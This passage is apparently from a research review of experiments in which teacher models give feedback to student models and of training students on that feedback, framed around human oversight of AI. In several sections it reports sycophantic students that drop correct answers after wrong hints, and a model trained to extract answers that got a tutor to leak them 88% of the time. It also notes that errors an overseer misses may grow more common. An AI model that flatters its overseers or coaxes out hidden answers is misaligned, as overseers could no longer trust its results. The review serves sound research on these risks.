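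Repetition seems to be part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues tried making the sampling more random with each round, which helped very little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any the student had already given helped more. On multiple-choice questions this more or less forces the student to eliminate options, but accuracy also rose on other tasks, though it stayed below the target.

They looked for deeper causes and found none:

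- **Confidence.** How confident a student was in its first answer didn't predict how much it improved on multiplication.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 wasn't consistently better or worse at correcting answers about well-known subjects, judged by views of their Wikipedia pages.
- **Complexity.** Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.
- **The questions themselves.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different ones. At least one of them failed on 29 GPQA questions, but only two questions defeated all three.

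The last result is the most useful, because every student would probably have failed if the question were flawed or the reference answer were wrong. The other checks are correlations or comparisons on a few tasks, so they make these causes less likely but don't rule them out.

A student may sometimes be right to resist a hint. Klissarov and colleagues published three conversations in which untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to use the hints it was given. In one, it wrongly insisted on a formula that goes to infinity in the middle of the interval. In another, it gave the valid approximation with the step term H(x) and kept it after two hints, one of which incorrectly described the approximation as invalid.

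The remaining conversation is about the equation

u_t + u²·u_x = u_xx − 1/(x−t)²

where the subscripts stand for derivatives. The task was to find how a solution behaves when x − t is large. The student answered −1/(x−t) and repeated this after each hint. The verifier accepted 1 + 1/√(x−t) from a trained version of the same model. If one substitutes either formula into the equation, the terms that fail to cancel are all smaller than 1/(x−t)², so both are correct to leading order. The published question is abridged, and the missing part may exclude solutions that shrink to zero. If it doesn't, the student was right both times it refused to change its answer, and the experiment counted this as a failure to learn.

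### How much room this leaves for people

Apart from such errors, these experiments estimate how much a student can gain from feedback under nearly ideal conditions. If GPT-4 still fails 10% of the programming problems with feedback from an expert who has the reference code, a human reviewer who is only allowed to comment would probably not do much better, though one who is allowed to rewrite the code could.

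The simulated expert was probably also more helpful than most users. Two raters compared its comments with real users' messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, and judged 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real ones. The raters found the real messages slightly more like a human expert's (30% versus 25%).

The novice and expert results give a rough range for how well GPT-4 might score with feedback from a human programmer. With a complete test suite, the range is 72.5% to 92.5%. Without test results, it is 46.0% to 89.7%, and the lower figure is GPT-4's score on its first attempt. Human review of a research plan is closer to the second case, where the value of the feedback depends almost entirely on what the reviewer knows.

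## Experiments that separate feedback from retries, teacher knowledge and leaked answers

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher had the answer, so their results can't show how much it would have helped without it. When Cupiał and colleagues had thirteen models teach one another without an answer key, they also measured what retries alone achieved. They used four sets of problems:

- **Omni-MATH**, 512 olympiad-level mathematics problems.
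- **Codeforces**, 512 programming problems, each with up to 16 tests that a program has to pass.
- **BBEH Linguini**, 300 puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard in which the student infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples.
- **ARC-AGI-1**, 400 grid puzzles.

Students had ten attempts. In the retry condition, the student saw its previous solution and a request to revise and correct it. In the self-feedback condition, a second copy of the student acted as the teacher.

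### How much retries explain

The table gives the average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth. The fourth column averages over all 169 pairs, and the last column uses whichever teacher turned out best for each student.

| Task | Retries alone | Self-feedback | Average teacher | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 35.1 |
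| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced about half of students' gain with their best teacher and at least 65% of their gain with an average one. Feedback itself added 10 to 17 points with the best teacher, 3 to 9 with an average teacher and 1.5 to 6 with self-feedback.

The effect of self-feedback varied widely between students. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B gained 53 points with its own feedback and 25 without it, but six of the thirteen students gained less with their own feedback than from retries alone.

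The figures for the best teacher are somewhat too high because Cupiał and colleagues chose that teacher by its results on the same problems. If all thirteen teachers were equally good, chance would still shift each score on a few hundred problems by roughly 2 points, and the highest score would be up to about 4 points above the average. The best teacher beat the average one by 5 to 9 points, so luck could explain a good part of that difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same model, Gemma 4 26B, was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students on Omni-MATH and eight on Codeforces. A short pilot would probably have identified that model.

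The retry baseline has problems too. Qwen3.5-27B solved 12% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt and 62% after retries alone. A model seems unlikely to find so many solutions just by being asked to revise. Many of its first answers may have been in the wrong format or cut off at the limit of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On ARC-AGI-1, Gemma 4 31B got 10.5% right on the first attempt in the retry runs but 53.3% in the self-feedback runs. The two conditions should have been identical up to that point, so something other than feedback must have differed. Comparing gains instead of final scores reduces the effect of this discrepancy. Without Gemma, the advantage of self-feedback over retries in final accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 falls from 8.7 points to about 5, while the advantage in gains hardly changes.

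The baseline also matches the number of attempts but not the amount of computation. A teacher can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each hint, which a student working alone could have used for more attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) controlled for this difference in tests of seven methods, most of which have a model plan, criticize its own work or debate with copies of itself. It compared each method with sampling several answers and taking the most common one, using the same total number of tokens. No method was reliably better in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse, all involving methods in which the model inspected its own output.

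Those models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and no verifier, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it casts doubt on the small gains from self-feedback. The gains from the best teachers are probably more reliable. In the main experiment, students made 71–87% of their total gain within the first five attempts, so another ten attempts without a teacher would probably add only a few points.

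### Student or teacher

Cupiał and colleagues also asked whether the student or the teacher matters more. For each task, they measured how much of the variation in gains across all 169 pairs was predictable from the student's identity alone, and then from the teacher's. The student accounted for 77–96% of the variation and the teacher for 1–12%. They conclude that results depend mainly on how well the student uses feedback.

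I don't think the numbers support this, because they describe the raw gain, which includes the gain from retries. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on Codeforces (68% against 57%) but finished behind it when averaged over all teachers (81% against 91%). The paper attributes this to Gemma's better use of feedback. Yet with retries alone, Gemma reached 84% and GPT-OSS-120B only 78%, so Gemma would have overtaken it without any feedback.

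Subtracting the gain from retries can also change which student looks best at using feedback. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-27B gained 59 points with its best teacher and Llama 3.1 8B gained 41. Without the gain from retries, 9 points remain for Qwen and 26 for Llama. Across the thirteen students, the gain from retries and the gain with the best teacher have a correlation of about 0.75, so much of what looks like skill at using feedback is the ability to improve by retrying.

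The percentages also depend on which models the researchers included. Their students ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which gained less than a point on ARC-AGI-1 even with its best teacher, to Qwen3.5-27B, which gained 63 points. When students differ this much, the teacher's share is bound to look small. Switching a given student from the worst teacher to the best raised its final accuracy by 9 to 16 points on average. This difference seems more relevant to oversight, because someone supervising a particular model can't swap it for one that learns better.

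Teachers might also have made more difference if they had seen more of the conversation. In the smaller experiment with four Gemma 4 models, the teacher and the student were shown either one earlier turn or five. Showing them five raised accuracy on Codeforces, averaged over the ten attempts, by about 21 points when the teacher was the stronger solver and by about 5 points in the other pairs.

Better solvers are often not better teachers, but part of this mismatch may arise because first-attempt accuracy is a poor measure of solving ability. In 29–41% of teacher pairs, depending on the task, the teacher that solved fewer problems on its first attempt got better results from students. The figure would be 50% if solving and teaching were unrelated. On Omni-MATH, Gemma 4 26B solved about 24% of the problems on its first attempt and GPT-OSS-120B about 55%, yet GPT-OSS-120B finished at 69.7% with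 Gemma's feedback and 61.5% with its own. But Gemma 4 26B reached 50% from retries alone, so its first attempts probably understate its ability.

### When the answer key matters

The experiment with the four Gemma 4 models also tested what an answer key adds. The figures below are accuracies averaged over the ten attempts, with five earlier turns visible.

| Task | Added to the teacher's prompt | Without it | With it |
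|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH Linguini | Final answer | 0.151 | 0.331 |
| Omni-MATH | Final answer | 0.428 | 0.475 |
| Omni-MATH | Full solution | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Final answer | 0.303 | 0.328 |
| Codeforces | Reference program | 0.547 | 0.556 |

On Linguini, the answer key raised accuracy after ten attempts from 0.195 to 0.463. The effect was much smaller on the other tasks, and on Omni-MATH the full solution helped no more than the final answer.

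This is probably because teachers could solve very few of the Linguini puzzles themselves. The thirteen models in the main experiment got only 3.7% of them right on the first attempt. A teacher that can't work out how a language forms its plurals can't identify which part of the student's rule is wrong. If it has the correct translation, it can compare that with the student's answer and work back to the mistake. Teachers could solve more of the mathematics problems themselves, and in programming they already had the test results.

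The answer key added little on ARC-AGI-1, even though the models solved only 10% of those puzzles on the first attempt. The teacher already had a partial answer key there from the verifier's report on the student's grid.

Therefore, 0.195 is a better guide than 0.463 for a human overseer who can't solve the problem and has no test results, but it is still optimistic because of the verifier.

### Detecting leaked answers

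The jump on Linguini could also have come from teachers with the key giving the answers away. To check, Cupiał and colleagues had another model read the correct solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply, and flag replies that revealed confidential information and made the problem trivial. They did this for Omni-MATH and Linguini with Gemma 4 26B as the student. No teacher leaked in more than 5% of its replies, but teachers with a key leaked more than teachers without one.

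The chance of a leak grows over a conversation, because a student can receive nine replies before its tenth attempt. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of containing a leak, 37% of students that needed all nine would see at least one, compared with 9% if the chance were 1%. The key raised accuracy on Linguini by 27 points, so a leak rate near 5% could explain much of the effect, while a rate near 1% could explain only a small part. Recomputing accuracy without the conversations that contain a leak would help show how much leaks contributed.

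The simplest way to detect leaks is to search for the answer in the text. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) did this for hints on 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The tutor, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, saw the correct answer and was told not to reveal it. The search flagged a hint if the answer appeared in it as a separate number. The highest rate was 8.3%, for the smaller tutor when its instructions and hints were in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or Thai. The larger tutor's highest rate was 2.2%.

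These percentages are shares of all problems, but the tutor wrote hints only for the problems the student got wrong. The 8.3% corresponds to nearly 10% of hints. One student, Aya-8B, solved most problems in the more widely used languages without help, so its rates per hint in those languages are three to four times the published ones. Tonga and colleagues also checked the hints that led to a correct answer, which is a better test of whether leaks explain the gains. In most languages, almost none of these hints contained the answer, though in Thai and Swahili more than 2% did.

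A text search for leaked answers produces both false positives and false negatives. If the answer is 8 and the problem mentions an 8-ounce bottle, the search flags a harmless hint about the 8-ounce bottle but misses a hint that gives the answer as "eight".

Hints that give away only the decisive step are still the more serious problem. Cupiał and colleagues published a conversation about an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle as an example of useful feedback. The student, Gemma 4 31B, had identified that the output consisted of four copies of a colored shape arranged in a cross, but had transformed some of them incorrectly. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, replied that the left copy was the original, the top one was rotated 90° clockwise, the right one 180° and the bottom one 270°. It also explained how the rotations changed the dimensions. The student only had to follow these instructions, and its next grid was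 correct.

The answer was a 17-by-17 grid, and the hint contained none of it, so no text search for the answer would have flagged the hint. The teacher didn't have the answer key and had apparently worked out the rule itself, so removing the key doesn't prevent this type of leak. The audit didn't cover ARC-AGI-1.

Masking has the same weakness, so Jiang and colleagues also hid the intermediate products in long multiplication. In their template for 19,365 × 12,534, these are 228,000,000, 10,146,000, 4,380,000 and 194,910. But researchers have to identify such steps separately for each type of problem. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) uses the same method and removes any passage that exposes the solution. Masking also shows how often a teacher leaks answers only if the researchers count what they remove.

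Model judges can recognize a leaked step, but only if their instructions define it as a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) instructs its judge to flag a hint only if it states the final answer or something mathematically equivalent, so methods and partial set-ups don't count. The ARC-AGI hint would pass under that definition, but a judge told to flag information that makes the problem trivial might well flag it. The difference between a 2% leak rate in one study and a 5% rate in another may therefore come more from how the studies define a leak than from their teachers.

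Judges that read one reply at a time can also miss an answer that a tutor reveals over several turns. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) describes this problem for AI tutors and recounts an experiment in which a model trained to extract answers got a tutor to leak 88% of the time. The students in the feedback experiments weren't trying to extract answers, so their low leak rates may not hold for a student that has learned to ask for them. Training that rewards correct answers could teach a student to do this.

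Another approach is to measure how much a text helps a model that doesn't have the answer key. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter model write explanations for 1,000 school mathematics problems, with and without the correct answer in its prompt. They then gave the same model only the first tenth of each explanation and asked for the answer. With the key still in the prompt, the model was right 99.7% of the time. When the key was removed, it was right 12.6% of the time, compared with 11.3% for explanations written without a key, so the openings revealed almost nothing about the answer.

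Researchers could also test hints by giving them to a copy of the student that hasn't attempted the problem. A large rise in the copy's accuracy would show that the hint contains much of the solution, however it is worded. It wouldn't show whether the hint gave too much help. Human tutors also give solutions away at times, so a simulated teacher shouldn't necessarily be expected to avoid it entirely.

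### Feedback about the wrong mistake

Even if the feedback leaks no answers, a student can do better than its retry baseline without using the content of the feedback. The retry condition includes no comment on the student's work, so perhaps any plausible comment would have helped. Researchers can control for this by giving equally detailed feedback about the wrong mistake.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) makes this comparison with seven models. Each model received a mathematics problem, a wrong answer caused by a known misconception, and instructions to act as a student who believed that answer was correct. A teacher then addressed the actual misconception, addressed a different one from the same area, or wrote only "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" The table shows how often four of the models switched to the correct answer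 on one of the two datasets.

| Simulated student | Actual misconception | Different misconception | Only told it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% |

For the first two models, the content of the feedback made almost no difference. One published example asks for x when |x + 1| = −14. The simulated student had answered 13, and the misdirected feedback explained that the bars apply to the whole expression. The student replied that it had forgotten an absolute value can never be negative, which the feedback hadn't mentioned, and correctly concluded there was no solution.

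This result is limited evidence about feedback in general because the student models were role-playing mistakes they hadn't made themselves, and most could already solve the problems. If a student gets 93% right after learning only that its answer was wrong, even perfect advice can add no more than 7 points. Do and colleagues tested whether models can imitate students with misconceptions and found that they mostly can't, at least when prompted to.

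The weaker Llama models are more informative about feedback because they had more room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B did 14 points better when the feedback addressed its actual misconception than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But feedback on a different misconception produced 9 of those points. So most of the benefit came from a detailed comment on roughly the right topic, and the correct diagnosis added only 5 points.

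Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, used a similar control without role-play. Two models wrote tests meant to expose faulty programs. After each round, they received either genuine feedback on which faulty programs each test had caught or a placebo with the same amount of information, in which tests and programs were matched at random. The share of faults caught with genuine feedback was between 0.5 points lower and 2 points higher than with the placebo. Liang and colleagues call the question unresolved. The feedback identified the faulty programs only by arbitrary labels, so a model couldn't have learned much about what to test next.

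The content of feedback matters in some cases. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested models on translating English requirements into a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Four models did 9.6 to 26.5 points better when the feedback identified the faulty part than when they were only told to try again. The differences were largest for two models with just 3 and 7 billion parameters. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found mixed results on planning puzzles. GPT-5 with extended thinking reached its best score, 68%, with one style of prompt and the most informative feedback, but with another style its score fell as the feedback became more informative. Two other models did as well when simply asked to continue as they did with any feedback.

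Feedback, like an answer key, may help a model most when the model couldn't have found the missing information itself, which would be consistent with all of these results. An expert's diagnosis should then help most on problems that the student can't solve by trying again. The gains of 10 to 17 points with the best teachers suggest that such problems are common. But the experiment had no control with misdirected feedback, so a detailed comment on the wrong mistake might have produced some of the same improvement.

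## Training students on a teacher's written feedback

The students in the experiments so far had no special training in using feedback. Such training can help a student make better use of a teacher's hints, solve more problems without hints, or both. A student that gets better at following hints may be no better at solving problems without them.

### How a dialogue trains the student

In two closely related projects, Klissarov et al. and Cook et al. train students on the dialogues described earlier. The teacher writes a hint after each rejected answer, and the whole dialogue earns a reward of 1 or 0.

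Cook and colleagues run eight such dialogues for each problem and compare them, using a standard reinforcement learning method, GRPO. The advantage of dialogue k, which determines how strongly it affects the student, is

A_k = (r_k − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_k is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight dialogues. If two of the eight succeed, those two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six get −0.6. Training then makes the student more likely to write what it wrote in the two successful dialogues and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

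If all eight dialogues fail, they all get the same reward, so the student learns nothing from the problem. Hints make this less common. A hypothetical student that solves a hard problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of failing all eight times. If hints raise its success rate to 20%, that chance falls to 17%.

In the basic version of this training, only the student's own tokens count in the update, so the student doesn't learn to write the hints, which are part of the prompt. But the reward covers the whole dialogue, so a wrong first answer also gets credit if the student succeeds later. Cook and colleagues limit this by discounting rewards by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so the first answer in a dialogue that succeeds on the third attempt gets a credit of 0.49 instead of 1.

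### Results with the teacher present

Both projects trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics from Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. On the first attempt, the student did about as well after dialogue training as after ordinary reinforcement learning, in which it gets one attempt and no hints. The dialogue-trained student's advantage grew with each hint. Cook and colleagues also gave the ordinary method four times as many attempts per problem, to make up for the extra text that dialogues generate, and the gap remained.

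A simpler method, training the student to reproduce its own turns from successful dialogues, worked less well than reinforcement learning.

The skill carried over to other subjects. After training on mathematics, the student made better use of hints on programming problems, where the teacher was given test results instead of a solution. Training on programming also helped with mathematics. Klissarov and colleagues then trained a stronger student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a private set of difficult mathematics problems. With hints, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. The table gives the student's accuracy, in percent, on three tasks outside mathematics, again with a teacher present.

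| Task | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain over the untrained model is 7 points, but two-thirds of it comes from Linguini. In the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, Linguini was also the task where an answer key made the most difference to the teacher. Dialogue training may therefore help most when the teacher knows a lot that the student can't work out. If so, a human overseer who, like the student, can't solve the puzzles shouldn't expect a gain of 14 points.

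These results also lack a retry baseline. Klissarov and colleagues observed that the untrained model often repeated its rejected answer word for word. A student that learned only to stop repeating itself would probably improve even if the hints were useless. Cook and colleagues have some evidence that training does more than that. After each hint, they measured the probability the student assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose over the conversation for a student trained on successful dialogues but showed no clear trend for the untrained student. Ruling out a few wrong answers to an open-ended mathematics problem wouldn't raise it by much, so the trained student was probably learning something from the hints.

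Dialogue training also helped when a simulated user gave the student a mathematics problem one detail at a time. The untrained student solved 62.7% of the problems, compared with 63.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.9% after dialogue training. When the student saw the whole problem at once, both trained versions solved about 94%.

Students seldom asked for missing details unless Cook and colleagues taught them to, by replacing some of the student's wrong answers in the training dialogues with questions. The same model wrote these questions, but with the teacher's private information in its prompt so that the questions would be useful. After training on these dialogues and further reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when a problem was incomplete. It also solved more of the Omni-MATH problems than a student that went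 through the same two stages without the added questions.

#### A student that trusts hints too much

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says. The risk seems real, because the teacher in the training dialogues has the solution or test results and gives hints only after wrong answers, so the student has little chance to learn when to reject a hint. In the earlier problem about large x − t, the trained student began with −1/(x−t), which appears to be correct, but dropped it after one hint.

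The invented overseer from the earlier formula shows how this could matter. Suppose training makes the student give in to her more often, so that it repairs 60% of the errors she notices, up from 40%, and abandons 60% of the right answers she objects to, up from 30%. If the student starts at 60% accuracy, her review now adds 7.2 points instead of 6. If it starts at 90%, her review lowers its accuracy to 83% instead of 87%. An experiment that gives hints only after wrong answers would show a large benefit from training at either starting accuracy.

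### Results without the teacher

A student's success with help doesn't show how much it has learned. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training tutor models, reports that a simulated student's gain leveled off at about 0.24 whether it worked out the answer or copied it.

Klissarov and colleagues tested the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash without a teacher on ten multi-turn tasks, including poker, Wordle and mazes. On seven, it did better than the untrained model and the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaging the ten published scores gives 53.5 for dialogue training, 48.8 for the untrained model and 48.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The averages printed with the scores are about 2 points lower, but the differences are nearly the same. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from two tasks, with gains of 19 points on a puzzle about grouping related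 words and 12.5 on mazes. The gains on poker and Wordle were only about 2 points, and the model got slightly worse at editing code.

These tasks still provide their own feedback. Wordle, for example, shows which letters are right. So the results suggest that the student had learned to use information it receives during a task, which is different from needing less of it.

#### Learning to predict the critique

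To help the student correct itself, Klissarov and colleagues also trained it to predict each of the teacher's hints from the conversation alone, without the solution the teacher had when writing the hint. This encourages the student to learn what usually goes wrong in attempts like the one it has just made. At test time, the student alternated between criticizing its own answer and revising it.

The student improved more with its own critiques than with hints from a teacher that had the solution. This is surprising because most models gain little from their own feedback. One possible reason is that the teacher had instructions not to reveal the answer, whereas the student could include any correction in its critiques. The verifier may also have helped, because if the researchers counted a problem as solved once any attempt was right, as they did in their other tests, the student never had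 to identify which of its answers was correct.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that predicting critiques helps, because it measures only the student's first attempt, made without help. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The student had two attempts during training, with a critique in between. The table gives first-attempt accuracy in percent.

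| Task | Untrained | One attempt, no critique | Two attempts with a critique | The same, plus predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |

Adding critiques to the dialogue made almost no difference to the student's accuracy when it worked alone, except on Binary Matrix, a puzzle with grids of zeros and ones. When the student also had to predict the critiques, its accuracy more than doubled on the other two puzzles and rose by 6 points on MATH-500.

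A critique contains much more information than a reward. If the student almost always fails, nearly all its rewards are zero, but it still gets an explanation of every failure. Song and colleagues describe cases in which reinforcement learning got stuck because the student claimed that every problem was impossible, and a teacher could point out this mistake in a critique. The untrained student solved almost none of the puzzles, so some of the critiques' value may have come from clearing up basic misunderstandings of the task. This could be why the gains in mathematics were so much smaller.

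Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with one sentence saying whether the answer was correct. This made little difference to first-attempt accuracy in ordinary two-attempt training on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying. The written critiques did clearly better than the one-sentence feedback when the researchers also trained the student to give its improved second answer on the first try.

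### Giving less credit for success with help

Another way to improve how well the student performs without a teacher is to reward it less when it needs a hint. *SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four-option multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. The student, Qwen3-4B, had at most two attempts. Its teacher was either another copy of the same model or the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

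A correct first attempt gets a reward of 1. A correct second attempt, made after a hint, gets μ, the average reward for first attempts in the same batch of training questions. With two attempts, μ is the share of first attempts that were correct. Wrong answers get no reward. Only the student's tokens count in the update.

Suppose the student answers 100 questions, gets 60 right alone, and gets 20 of the remaining 40 right after a hint. Then μ is 0.6, and the average reward over all 140 attempts is 0.51. The reward for a right answer without help is 0.49 above this average, and the reward for a right answer after a hint is only 0.09 above it. The table compares this with two simpler rules that Liu and colleagues tried. The middle columns are for the invented example, before the usual division by the standard deviation. The last two columns give the real student's accuracy, in percent, when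 it worked alone.

| Reward after a hint | Right alone, above average by | Right after a hint, above average by | Accuracy, same model as teacher | Accuracy, 27B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.43 | 0.43 | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| μ | 0.49 | 0.09 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

Without a teacher, the student reached 73.9% using a standard reinforcement learning method with one attempt. So when success with a hint earned the full reward, training with a teacher was worse than training without one. The stronger teacher hurt the student more than the weaker one did under this rule, but helped more under the μ rule.

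Liu and colleagues say the student learns to rely on help. In their training curves, full reward made accuracy with hints rise faster early on, but accuracy without hints didn't follow. This could be because much of the training strengthened answers that the student could give only with a hint in its prompt. That is a simpler explanation than the student failing on purpose to get a hint, since in the update rule as they give it, a wrong first attempt earns nothing even if the second succeeds. Guessing could add to the problem, because a student that has ruled out one of four options has a one in three chance of guessing right.

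The content of the hints seems to matter. Accuracy was 76.2% when the second attempt followed hints from the stronger teacher, and 70.6% when it followed a fixed request to try again. However, the test had just 434 questions, and the 50 in biology account for almost half of the drop under full reward. The 2.3-point advantage over standard reinforcement learning is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

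### Whether the teacher should have the answer

Liu and colleagues also compared teachers that had the correct answer with teachers that didn't. In most cases, the student did worse on its own if its teacher had the answer. The researchers suggest that some teachers gave too much away despite their instructions, and that others worked backwards from the answer instead of examining the student's reasoning. One exception was in chemistry, where a Qwen3-8B student taught by a copy of itself did better when the teacher had the answer.

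In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a study of agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The student handled customers' requests for an airline or a retailer (τ²-Bench) and, in a separate set of tasks, bought products in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed each step afterwards. If it judged a step wrong, it wrote a first-person critique, such as "I skipped the required verification", and the action the student should have taken.

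The student then learned to write the critique and the corrected action after seeing its mistake. At test time, it had no teacher and didn't have to critique its own work. Across four students and both sets of tasks, this raised success by an average of 8.4 points over training on the corrected actions alone, though one student's gain of 27 points on WebShop accounts for a good part of that. Training on the critiques alone also worked better than training on the corrections alone with the mistake kept in the prompt.

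On the customer service tasks, the teacher's privileged information included the correct actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden situation. The table shows the success rates (%) of three students working alone.

| Student | Untrained | Critiques without privileged information | Critiques with privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
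| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

Removing the privileged information lowered success by 7.5 points on average. Students still gained about 7 points from the less informed critiques, roughly half their gain from the fully informed ones.

#### What could reconcile the results

In *SocraticPO*, the verifier has already rejected the answer before the teacher writes anything, whereas Zeng and colleagues' teacher has to identify the wrong steps itself. A list of correct actions makes this much easier. Without the list, the teacher may overlook a serious mistake or criticize a harmless step, and the student then learns from that faulty feedback. In the earlier formula, privileged information can therefore improve both the detection rate c and the false-alarm rate f in the agent study, but neither in *SocraticPO*.

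The answer keys also differ in content. A multiple-choice key gives only a letter, which doesn't explain the student's mistake. From a list of required actions and the customer's situation, the teacher can see where the student went wrong and why. Liu and colleagues say that a reference solution could improve the hints if the teacher used it to diagnose the error without revealing the answer.

The critique also has a different role in training. In *SocraticPO*, the student reads the hint and earns a reward for the answer that follows, so if the hint gives away the answer, the student is rewarded for copying. Zeng and colleagues deliberately give the student the correct action as something it must learn to write, so revealing it isn't a failure. The risk is that the critique relies on facts the student could not have known. On WebShop, they told the teacher to mention only what the student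 could see on the screen.

However, hints based on a solution can also help when the student only reads them. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete tasks in simulated apps by writing code. If most of a student's eight attempts at a task failed, another model read the attempts and a reference solution, then wrote a short instruction. The student tried the task again with this instruction in its prompt and was trained only on these new attempts. At test time, it worked without such instructions. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method raised the average score from 10.6 to 16.7 for Qwen3-4B, from 25.6 to 27.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 27.2 to 32.5 for Gemma 4 E4B.

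The length of the tasks may explain why this worked. Su and colleagues measured how much the instruction changed the probability of each action in successful attempts. In 78% of these attempts, only one turn accounted for a fifth or more of the total effect. The instruction might tell the student which function to call, but the student still had to process the data, fix its errors and finish the task. The reward strengthened those steps too. A multiple-choice question involves only one choice, so a hint that determines it leaves the student much less to practice.

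Their method also compares attempts made with an instruction only with each other, not with unaided attempts. They got better results by giving instructions only for tasks the student mostly failed. When they trained Qwen3-8B on attempts with and without instructions for every task, its average score fell to 20.1, below the score from ordinary reinforcement learning.

No experiment has varied all these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Who finds the mistake seems the most relevant to human oversight. A human reviewer without a verifier is closer to the teacher in the agent study, which had no privileged information. That teacher's students gained 2 to 10 points.

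#### Better alone, worse with help

Zeng and colleagues also measured how well students did when the teacher was present at test time and replaced any action it judged wrong. The table gives WebShop success rates, in percent, before and after training on critiques.

| Student | Alone, before | Alone, after | With teacher, before | With teacher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 80 | 72 |
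| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 80 | 68 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 81 | 75 |

After training, every student scored higher alone but lower with the teacher. The teacher's corrections added between 37 and 57 points before training, and between 5 and 16 afterwards. The scores with the teacher are all whole numbers, which suggests a single run on each of the 100 test tasks, so any one of the three drops in those scores could be chance. On the customer service tasks, however, training improved success both with and without the teacher.

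Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had stopped making the mistakes the teacher could catch, while the mistakes that remained had become more serious. The same could happen with a human overseer. If a student learns from her critiques, more and more of its remaining errors will be ones she doesn't notice, and she will find less to correct in later reviews even if the work still contains serious mistakes.

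## Training students to imitate a teacher that has seen the solution

A teacher can also train a student without writing any feedback. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and at each position in it, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. "On-policy" means that the student wrote the text. In older forms of distillation, the student learned to copy text written by the teacher, so it wasn't trained to continue after mistakes that the teacher wouldn't make.

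The quantity to minimize is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At position t it is

D(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ_v π_S(v | o_t) · log [ π_S(v | o_t) / π_T(v | o_t, z) ]

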